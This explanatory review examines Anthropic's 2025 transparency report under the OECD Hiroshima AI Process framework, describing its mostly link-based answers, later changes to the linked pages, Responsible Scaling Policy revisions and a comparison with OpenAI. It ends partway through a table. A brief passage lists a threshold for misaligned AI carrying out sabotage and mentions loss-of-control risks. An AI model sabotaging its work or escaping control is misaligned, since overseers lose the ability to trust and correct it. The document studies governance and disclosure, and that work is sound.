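# Anthropic's 2025 Report Under the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

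## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023 under Japan's presidency to agree on how organisations should govern advanced AI. The G7 has since produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed its first answers in April 2025, and the OECD has published Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) in full on its website.

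How much a reader can learn from Anthropic's report depends on what Anthropic wrote, what the OECD asked, and what the OECD checks before publishing.

### The Code of Conduct

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the group would cover subjects ranging from copyright to disinformation. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the resulting code of conduct and called on developers to commit to it (G7, 2023).

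The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* runs to eight pages and consists mainly of 11 actions. In shortened form, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
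4. share information and report incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance, risk management and privacy;
6. invest in security, both physical and digital, and guard against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarking, where that is technically feasible;
8. put research on societal, safety and security risks first;
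9. build systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 adds a few paragraphs of detail under each heading, some of it quite specific. Under Action 1, developers commit to pay attention to dangers that include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under Action 3, they should publish a transparency report on every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Action 6 includes a programme for detecting insider threats.

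The Code is not binding. It mostly uses "should" and "are encouraged to", and it repeats the phrase "as appropriate" throughout. The G7 asks developers to act in proportion to the risk while governments work on more lasting rules. Because the Code contains no numerical threshold or test of compliance, outsiders need a description of what a company does to judge whether it follows the Code. The G7 anticipated this and promised in the Code to work on monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable".

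### The 2024 pilot

Keeping that promise took a little over 15 months. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) committed ministers to finding ways, with the OECD's support, to monitor how organisations apply the Code. They wanted to foster accountability and find out what effect the Code was having.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from outside experts and tested it that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the countries, which do not include France or Italy. The participants included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. Their answers stayed confidential to encourage candour, but the G7 expected answers to the final questionnaire to be public.

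Their complaints explain much about the form that followed. According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), 14 of the 20 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Thirteen wanted freer formatting, such as bullet points or hyperlinks. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, with word limits and examples to keep answers concise and consistent across organisations. Nine wanted explanations of terms they found ambiguous, such as "unreasonable risks".

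The requested hyperlinks save filers work but move the substance elsewhere. Word limits, which were also requested, would push every filer towards the same kind of text if combined with a model answer. The OECD accepted links in the final form and set no length limit. The form's first question is how the filer's organisation defines or classifies "unreasonable risks".

### Version 1 of the questionnaire

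The OECD launched the questionnaire, which it calls the reporting framework, on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April and rolling submissions after that. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to actions in the Code. Anthropic answered version 1 in 2025. The OECD (2026) launched a streamlined version 2.0 in May 2026.

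| Section of version 1 | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
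| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The questionnaire's sections do not match the code's actions one to one. Section 1 combines risk assessment (Action 1) with information sharing (Action 4), security (Action 6) and technical standards (Action 10). Section 3 covers public reporting on systems (Action 3), as well as information sharing, governance policies, standards and data handling. Information sharing comes up in four of the seven sections and standards in five. Much of the repetition that pilot participants disliked therefore remains, and a filer who is asked much the same question three or four times has good reason to write one answer and refer back to it.

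A typical question, from section 2, is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?", followed by an empty box. Only one question in the form, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, takes a plain yes or no. Seventeen others are worded as yes-or-no questions ("Does your organization ...") but leave space for text.

Some questions have several parts. The longest, on information security, has five numbered parts, which cover how the organisation assesses cybersecurity risks, how it protects trade secrets and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), how it handles vulnerabilities, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. All five share a single answer box, so an organisation can skip one without leaving a visible blank.

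According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD set no page limit and no structured format. Filers also chose whether to describe the whole company, particular models or a mixture. Nothing in the form forces them to give detail, but the review says they were expected to go beyond yes and no, explain their methods and give concrete information about their policies.

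### The aim of comparability

When the OECD (2025) launched the questionnaire, it announced that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The technology-law blog Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) also said that companies could present their efforts in a standardised form that allowed comparison with others. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, published its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) the day before the first deadline. The statement welcomed a "common format" that could make it easier to compare how companies reduce risk.

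This aim is a fair standard for judging any single report because it is the OECD's own. Someone who reads two developers' answers to the same question should be able to tell how their practices differ. To make that possible, each answer has to describe a practice, and both have to cover roughly the same thing, whether a company or a model. The reader also needs to know the date each description applies to. The form ensures that both developers get the same question, but it is up to them to meet these other conditions.

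The range of organisations filing reports makes comparison even harder. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems. Bogen and colleagues explain that the OECD opened the questionnaire to organisations that develop or deploy "advanced AI systems", and defined these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That definition covers many systems that are not at the frontier.

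### What filing means

Filing is voluntary. An organisation qualifies if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. At the end of version 1 the filer ticks a box to confirm that the information is accurate and truthful at the time of submission.

After that, the OECD makes only basic checks. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a page of rules for organisations trying out the successor form, the Secretariat verifies that the filer comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD also says on its current portal that it does not screen or redact reports before publication, and that filers alone are responsible for their accuracy.

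Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the form appear by name and logo on the OECD's site, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that this listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

Under the same rules, the OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without filing, ignores a request for further information, gives information it does not believe to be accurate, or acts inconsistently with its own report. This last ground gives a report some weight as a public promise. But the OECD does not commit to looking for such conduct, so someone outside the OECD would usually have to notice it first.

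The limits of the link check matter most for a report that consists largely of references to other pages. The OECD accepts an "answer by link", which only names another page or section where the information can be found, as long as the page opens. It doesn't check whether the page contains what the question asked for. The company can also rewrite the page later, while the report keeps its original date.

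### The first round

Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to complete the questionnaire: Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies. According to the dates on the OECD's portal, seven of them had published their reports by the deadline, including Anthropic, whose report appeared on deadline day. Five more followed within eight days, and Amazon's appeared on 31 October.

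The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports together, and there were 25 by the end of 2025. Other sources give different totals because they used different cut-off dates. The OECD's analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 submissions, and Bogen and colleagues worked from the 24 submitted by late November. Of those 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the 24 came from organisations with 250 or more employees, and three from organisations with fewer than 10. The first 19 included reports from OpenAI, Google and a preparatory school in South Korea.

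### Anthropic's own documents

Anthropic's report relies on a few of the company's other publications. The Transparency Hub is the part of Anthropic's website that describes its models, safety practices and voluntary commitments. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, is Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its capabilities, limits and safety test results.

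The most important page in the Transparency Hub is Voluntary Commitments, which arranges Anthropic's practices by theme and ends each passage with a list of related outside commitments, often including the G7 Code. In November 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reported that the company had put online an account of 72 commitments made over the previous 16 months. When the OECD's questionnaire arrived the following February, Anthropic already had a public text organised around much the same subjects.

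## What Anthropic wrote on the form

The OECD has published two copies of Anthropic's 2025 report. The copy on the current portal, Anthropic's main entry for that year, is dated 15 April 2025. The older copy, Anthropic (2025), is a ten-page PDF from the OECD's previous reporting site and is dated 22 April. Neither copy includes an explanation for the different dates. The answers are the same apart from small differences in typography. The PDF preserves the web addresses behind the links but omits the seven comment fields that appear in the portal copy, one at the end of each section. Anthropic has since filed a separate report for the second quarter of 2026, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026.

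### How the 39 answers divide

The OECD letters the questions within each section, so question 2g is the seventh question of section 2. The count below sorts Anthropic's answers into three types. An answer is by link if it refers the reader to another page or section and contains no statement about Anthropic's own practice. It is mixed if it contains such a statement and also refers the reader elsewhere. It stands alone if Anthropic answered without referring the reader elsewhere.

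| Section of version 1 | By link | Mixed | Stands alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
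| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **33** | **3** | **3** | **39** |

Answers given by link make up 85% of the report. Answers 3a, 4a and 4f rely only partly on links, and 1d, 4b and 5a stand alone.

The answer to question 7c is hard to classify. The OECD asks whether the organisation prioritises AI projects that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals, and requests examples. Anthropic names a section of the Transparency Hub and adds that the section highlights its use of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against a written set of principles, to align its models with human values. Because the added clause describes the linked section, 7c is counted here as an answer by link. Counting it as mixed would make the totals 32 and four. Anthropic does not say on the form which development goal the method serves.

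In 1e, Anthropic points to information on "incentive programs such as bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, and in 4h to its "compliance and security certifications". Readers can infer that the company has both, but not what the bounties cover or which certifications it holds.

Anthropic answered all eight questions on risk management and information security with links, and did the same for all eight on research and wider benefits. Every question in section 7 asks for examples, and the closest Anthropic came to giving one there was Constitutional AI.

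Anthropic also gave word-for-word identical answers to five pairs of questions. In 1c the OECD asks how the organisation tests whether a model is ready to leave development, and in 2b how test results lead to action on risks. Anthropic answered both by citing the section "Internal and External Risk Assessments". It also gave one answer to 6d, on reducing the socio-economic and environmental risks of AI, and 7a, on increasing the benefits. The questionnaire is repetitive enough to excuse some of this, but testing a model and acting on the results are separate steps, and a company that tests well may still respond badly to what it finds.

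The links are not very precise. Of the 50 in Anthropic's answers, 35 lead to the Voluntary Commitments page as a whole, so the reader must look for the right heading. Some of the others don't match the text. In 2d and 2e Anthropic refers to the Hub's Model Report, which covers its individual models, but the PDF doesn't link to it in either place. In 3e Anthropic names a section on public reporting, but the link appears to lead to an address for security and privacy. An OECD check that the links open would not catch these errors.

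### The statements on the form

Without the references, Anthropic's own statements come to about 280 words. More than a third of those words answer question 5a, on how users can know that they are dealing with an AI system. Anthropic writes that its marketing and its sign-up process present Claude as an AI assistant, and gives four examples:

- a reminder to people who sign up for an account on Claude.ai;
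- disclaimers in the consumer terms of service;
- reminders during conversations that Claude can make mistakes;
- documentation that tells developers about the nature of the AI and how best to build with it.

This is one of the more useful answers in the report because anyone with an account can check most of it. It has less detail on products that other companies build with Claude. Anthropic mentions guidance for those developers but does not say on the form whether they must tell their users that the product runs on an AI model.

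The answer on staff training (4b) is the most complete. It covers who takes part, what they are taught and roughly when, in enough detail to compare with another developer's answer. All staff receive security and privacy training, and they read and acknowledge the policies when they join and every year after that. New staff also learn about the RSP, and the company gives regular updates on it at all-staff meetings. Anthropic does not mention any further training for the people who run safety tests or decide on releases, though the OECD's question is about "relevant staff".

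Question 3a, on public documentation, has three numbered parts, and Anthropic numbered its replies to match. In the first reply, on how often it updates its reports, Anthropic refers to the Hub and to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model. It gives the frequency in the second reply, where it says it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release and updates the Hub accordingly. This is close to a promise, and outsiders can check it at every release. The amount of documentation can still vary, since an addendum to an existing card may be much shorter than a new card.

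The third reply is the boldest claim in the report. The OECD lists several kinds of information and asks which of them the organisation makes public:

- the details and results of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, including risks to human rights;
- assessments of the system's effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
- the results of red-teaming and other tests of readiness for release;
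- the system's abilities, and the limits that bear on where people should use it;
- other technical documentation and instructions, if relevant.

Anthropic replied that its public documentation includes all of it. It did not say where each item is or whether the claim applies to every model it offers. A single missing item, such as an evaluation of risks to human rights, would make the claim false, and a reader would have to check the documentation item by item to verify it.

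In 4a the OECD asks how the organisation has built AI risk management into its governance, and when it updates its policies. Anthropic begins by saying it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. It says this status aligns its corporate governance with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and that it builds frontier models both to do safety research and to sell useful products. The answer describes the company's purpose but not who assesses risks or who can stop a release. Anthropic refers readers to the Hub's section on the RSP for those details and for when it updates its policies.

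The other mixed answer is to question 4f, where the OECD asks whether and how the organisation shares information about incidents with others, and whether it reports them publicly. Anthropic refers to the Hub, and the only specific fact it adds is that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, it has signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement is a real and checkable commitment, and the PDF links to the Forum's own pages about it. But an agreement "designed to facilitate" sharing does not show how much Anthropic has shared. Anthropic does not list incidents among the subjects covered, and it does not say on the form whether it reports them publicly.

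The last and shortest statement is Anthropic's "yes" to question 1d, on the use of incident reports. This was the only question that did not allow a longer answer.

Of the other yes-or-no questions, Anthropic answered "yes" outright to only one, on staff training. For most of the rest, a reader can guess that a reference to a section on the subject means yes. That guess is unsafe for 5b, where the OECD asks whether the organisation uses watermarks, labels or similar means to let people identify AI-generated content. Anthropic names the section "Transparency of AI Generation", an answer a company could give whether it watermarks its output or has decided against it.

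### Question 2g

Anthropic's answer on information security is the clearest example of how much answering with a link can leave unclear. The question has five parts, covering cyber risk, model weights, vulnerabilities, the frequency of reviews and insider threats. Anthropic answered all five in one sentence, citing two sections of the Voluntary Commitments page, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and "Risk Assessment and Mitigation", without saying which section answers which part.

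The first is at least on the subject, and Anthropic's archived copy of the page confirms that it existed. Its title suggests that the answer to the question about insider threats is yes, but "safeguards" could mean anything from background checks to active monitoring, and the OECD asked specifically about a detection programme. The second is much broader. Elsewhere on the form, Anthropic cites five sections under "Risk Assessment and Mitigation": the RSP, risk identification, risk assessments, monitoring after release, and information sharing. Someone who wanted to know only how often Anthropic reviews its security would have to search all five, as well as the section on cybersecurity.

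A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and the OECD now tells filers on its portal to leave out confidential and sensitive information. These reasons justify caution about access controls, but they hardly apply to the parts on insider threats and how often reviews happen. Anthropic could have answered those with a yes or no and a time interval, which would have given an attacker very little.

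The answer was still acceptable to the OECD, which set the same basic checks for version 1 as for the 2.0 pilot. The OECD also reserved the right to request further information privately. Public readers, who have no such right, can learn from the form alone only where Anthropic says its security practices are described.

### What the form leaves out

Anthropic does not mention its board of directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the report. The trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the power to elect directors, and Anthropic describes the trust on its current Voluntary Commitments page. Anthropic also does not name an officer responsible for risk. The OECD did not ask for names, so these omissions break no rule. But the board and the trust would have been an obvious part of an answer to 4a, and readers would have learned more about how the company controls risk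 from them than from its legal form.

On the form itself, Anthropic does not name any type of catastrophic risk, describe a capability threshold or identify a technical standard that it follows. It does not give the number of incidents, tests or safety staff. The only model it identifies by version is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the only outside organisation it names is the Frontier Model Forum.

At the end of each section, the OECD invited "further comments" and documents on implementation. All seven of these fields read "No answer provided" in the portal copy. Anthropic could have used any of them to give the date or version of the pages it linked.

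That omission matters because the questionnaire ends with a declaration that the answers are accurate at the time of submission. The declaration clearly covers Anthropic's few direct statements, but the OECD does not say whether it also covers the linked text in the 33 answers by link. If it does not, Anthropic confirmed little more than where the information is. If the linked text is covered, a reader needs it as it stood in April 2025, but Anthropic's answer to 2d refers to the Model Report for "the latest information" on training data and bias, which suggests reading the current version instead.

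## What the linked pages disclosed and how they changed

Most of Anthropic's 39 answers refer the reader to the Voluntary Commitments page, which neither of the OECD's copies of the report preserves. The nearest record is Anthropic's archived copy for January to June 2025. It is dated 19 November 2024, a week before Swift reported the page's launch. That date can't be right for the whole text, because one passage describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which Anthropic launched in February 2025. Anthropic evidently edited the page without changing the date, so the archived text could come from any time between February and June.

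It is probably close to what a reader saw in April, because it has every section of the page that Anthropic names on the form, under the same heading.

### The page in early 2025

On catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote that it had adopted capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI that carries out AI research on its own. It did not specify the capability level for either threshold. It also studied risks in other areas, including hacking, discrimination, child safety and elections.

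The page lists nine risk-assessment techniques that Anthropic says it "may employ". They include evaluations at "defined intervals", which Anthropic doesn't specify there, and red-teaming by staff and outsiders for problems such as deception and fraud. The outside evaluators Anthropic names are the British and American AI safety institutes and the nonprofit METR. Anthropic had also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

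For systems already in use, Anthropic ran two private bug bounty programmes, one for model safety and one for security. It also offered a public form for reporting security flaws and an email address for users with safety concerns. On transparency, it promised to publish a model card (an older name for a system card) or an addendum with each new model, and it linked to the RSP, its research and its usage policy.

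The page was thinnest on governance. It had nothing on the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or who approves a release.

### Questions that the links answered

Anthropic gave a useful answer to question 2c, on when and how testing takes place in secure environments, and it could be compared with another developer's. Anthropic ran internal evaluations on its own infrastructure. Outside testers reached the models through Anthropic's API, with "zero data retention" settings to prevent storage of the content. Anthropic protected the models with multifactor authentication, checks on each user, and two-party controls, which stop one person from gaining access alone.

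The link for 1f, on independent experts and reports from third parties, also worked. Readers could find the names of the evaluators and four ways to report a problem, but not what the evaluators tested or how much access they had.

The form's first question, 1a, asks how the company defines "unreasonable risks". The page came close to a definition. On it, Anthropic explained that models past a capability threshold would present "intolerable levels of risk" under its current safeguards. This was the best answer to the question, but by 28 August 2025, within five months of the filing, Anthropic had replaced it with a plainer statement that the thresholds correspond to different levels of required protection.

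### Questions that the links left open

Question 2g asks about information security in five parts. The main section that Anthropic cited in response has "Insider Threat" in its heading, but none of the six points under it mentions insiders, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic's only statements about frequency were that it reviewed its threat models regularly and took part in outside testing "periodically".

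For model weights, the most relevant fact on the page is two-party control, but it appears in the section Anthropic cited for 2c, not in either section it cited for 2g. The bug bounties and reporting form, which address vulnerabilities, do appear in the second section cited for 2g. However, Anthropic described how reports arrive but not what it does with them.

Question 4d is unanswered because of the same gap. The OECD asks whether the company documents the steps it takes on reported incidents and keeps those records, but the link leads to the list of reporting channels, which doesn't mention records.

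On question 5b, about watermarks and labels, Anthropic said that Claude could produce only text, that watermarking is "most commonly applied to image outputs", and that it was following developments. This suggests that Anthropic did not watermark Claude's output, though it never said so. Anthropic's phrase "most commonly" also implies that developers can watermark other things. It did not mention labels or technical standards, which the question also covers. A plain "no" on the form would have been shorter and clearer than the link.

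For 7c, on projects that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals, the reader found three projects, all run by Anthropic's customers rather than by Anthropic itself. Juni Learning used Claude for tutoring, BrainBox AI helped building operators cut their energy use, and Pfizer looked for cancer treatments. Anthropic did not mention the UN's goals or claim to have given such projects priority, though the three are easy to match with the goals on education, climate and health.

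### Training data and the system card

For 2e, on intellectual property, Anthropic referred readers to its Model Report and the training data section of the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Anthropic trained the model on public internet pages, non-public data from third parties, material from data-labelling services and paid contractors, and data it generated itself. The company's web crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may copy. The crawler does not access password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHA tests.

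Under these rules, Anthropic respects an owner's refusal of permission. The rules don't settle how it treats a copyrighted work on a site without such a file, or in a dataset it obtained from someone else. The section never mentions copyright, although the OECD's question does.

The same information answers question 3d better, but only in brief outline. That question asks about the sources of training data "as appropriate", including the work of annotators. Anthropic listed types of source, including labelling services and contractors, but named no dataset or supplier and gave no proportions.

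The system card is most useful for questions where Anthropic did not link to it. In 4a the OECD asked how risk management fits into the company's governance, and the form left out who decides. The card describes the process for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some detail:

1. A group called the Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report on its abilities.
2. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised that report.
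3. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and decided which AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of required safeguards, applied to the model.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversaw the process, and the model went out under ASL-2.

The card also has a good answer to question 2b, on how test results lead to action, but the link given for 2b led only to the list of nine techniques. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people some help in trials on tasks that stand in for weapons work. In response, it sped up its work on filters and monitoring, and warned that its next model might well need ASL-3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

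In 3a, Anthropic claims that its public documentation includes everything on the OECD's list. The card's table of contents has sections on child safety, bias, misuse and catastrophic risks, but none on human rights or privacy, both of which the OECD mentions. Work on bias touches on human rights, and other public documents may cover the rest, but Anthropic named none, so the claim remains unproven.

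### Training on users' conversations

Among the later changes to the page, the one about users' conversations probably affects the most people. Answers 2f and 3c both link to the section on personal data. In early 2025, Anthropic stated there that "by default" it did not train its models on prompts or outputs from free, Claude Pro or API users. This wording allowed training on data from users who opted in, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released the month after the filing, were trained partly on such data.

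Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a notice dated 28 August, changed the terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether Anthropic could train on their new or resumed chats, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep users' data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. The change did not apply to business, government or education services, or to the API.

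Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the old policy, Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had switched the setting on, whereas it may now do so unless the user switches it off.

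By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had removed the promise about the default from its Voluntary Commitments page. It now writes there that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings", without repeating that the change excluded business customers. On another current page, Anthropic lists the user data it trains on and refers to users who have "opted into" training. The list also includes chats that users submit as feedback and chats flagged for breaking the usage policy, apparently regardless of the user's setting.

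The answer published by the OECD has not changed and is still dated 15 April 2025. Anyone who follows its link today could easily conclude that Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025 that it trained on chats unless users objected, which was not its policy then. Anthropic has broken no rule, because it vouched for its answers only as of the time of submission.

The Model Report has a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic answered 3d with a link to that page. In October 2026, the page's first entry was for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose training data may include chats that users have allowed Anthropic to use. The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since retired, is still there at the end, with the statement that Anthropic did not train that model on user data.

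### The Responsible Scaling Policy after April 2025

Version 2.1 of the RSP took effect on 31 March 2025 and was in force when Anthropic filed. Version 2.2 replaced it within a month of the filing, and five more versions had followed by July 2026.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

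Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's core 2023 safety commitment about stopping training. The new version also added requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report assessing overall risk every three to six months. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

The thresholds changed as well. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, there are four:

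- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where it could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in important fields, including AI itself.

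Anthropic has dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds and, since the April 2025 page, added sabotage. It has also redefined thresholds between versions. In version 3.0, AI crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4, it crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

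The page's summary of the policy shows little of how much the commitment behind it changed. All three versions of the page contain the same sentence, in which Anthropic promises additional safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds.

In the same section, Anthropic now describes its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it wrote to comply with regulation including SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It also covers protecting model weights (question 2g) and responding to safety incidents (question 4d). Because the framework came after Anthropic's filing, readers in 2026 may find better answers to those two questions there than in the filing.

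### Other changes to the page

| Subject | Some questions that lead there | First half of 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from employees | 1f, 4d | No mention | Three internal channels and a policy against retaliation |
| Governance | 3b, 4g | No mention of the board or trust | A section on corporate governance, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| System cards | 3e | With each new model | With each new model family |
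| Watermarking | 5b, 6b | Text output only; Anthropic follows developments | Text and voice output; Anthropic is preparing to comply with new laws |
| Public benefit | 7c, 7d | Three business customers | Partnerships and programmes, including $200 million with the Gates Foundation |

Anthropic first described its employee channels in the version of 28 August 2025. They were an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the RSP. These channels would have strengthened several answers about how the company learns of risks.

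The governance section, which was added later, explains that the trust can, over time, appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic's answer on governance, 4a, doesn't link to it. The section falls under "Public Awareness", which Anthropic cited in its answers to 3b and 4g, on sharing the results of evaluations and research.

On the form, Anthropic promised a system card or an addendum with each model release. By August 2025, it promised one on the linked page only with each new model family, so its earlier answer to the OECD is now stricter than the page it cites. In practice, Anthropic seems to have followed the stricter version, publishing an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 and separate cards for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

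Text added later can also make the old report look better than it was. The Gates Foundation partnership is a far better answer to questions 7c and 7d than the three customers were, but it appears in neither of the 2025 versions. Other links have become less precise. The section that Anthropic cited for insider threats is now called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and it still doesn't mention insiders.

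### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic and other large AI companies accepted voluntary commitments from the Biden administration, including security tests before release and investment in cybersecurity. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported on 6 March, about six weeks before the filing, that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. The article relied on The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

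If Anthropic did remove the White House commitments, it had restored them by the 28 August version, which lists them fourth of eight at the end. The archived copy for early 2025 lists them in the same place, but it could date from before the deletion. In that copy, Anthropic named the G7 Code among the "related commitments" under particular passages but never named the White House commitments there, so a reader could see that Anthropic had made them but not which practices were meant to fulfil them.

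### Anthropic's dated archives

Anthropic now offers archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, at the foot of the current version. Readers can use them to check most of the 2025 answers against the page roughly as it read at the time. The copies also make the old wording on user data much easier to find.

The archive is only a partial remedy because the OECD's links still open the current page, and the form doesn't mention that older versions are further down. The archive also keeps only one copy per half-year, so it can miss changes made in between. The copy for early 2025 doesn't show the reported deletion in March.

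## Other developers' reports and the outside reviews

The OECD asked every filer the same 39 questions, so Anthropic's answers can be compared with its competitors'. OpenAI (2025), Google (2025), Microsoft (2025) and Amazon (2025) all gave their reports the same title as Anthropic's, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The OECD published OpenAI's report nine minutes after Anthropic's, Microsoft's earlier the same day, and Google's three days later. Amazon's dates from 31 October, six months after the others.

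Anthropic's report is ten pages long. Bogen and colleagues list Amazon's at 23 pages, the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi's at 18, and that of ABEJA, a smaller Japanese company, at ten. Page counts are a poor guide to quality because they include the OECD's own questions, which fill much of a short report, and because a long answer can still contain very little.

Four of the questions make a better test: how the company defines unreasonable risk (1a), secures its systems (2g), and governs risk (4a), and whether it marks AI-generated content (5b). Anthropic answered them in about 130 words and OpenAI in about 1,100. The table shows what each company disclosed on the form itself.

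| Developer | What happens at a risk threshold (1a) | Insider-threat team or programme (2g) | How often it reviews security (2g) | Body that oversees risk (4a) | Output it marks (5b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Link only | Link only | Link only | None named | Link only |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release or further development | Yes | Outside audit at least yearly | Senior leaders' group and a board committee | Images, video, audio |
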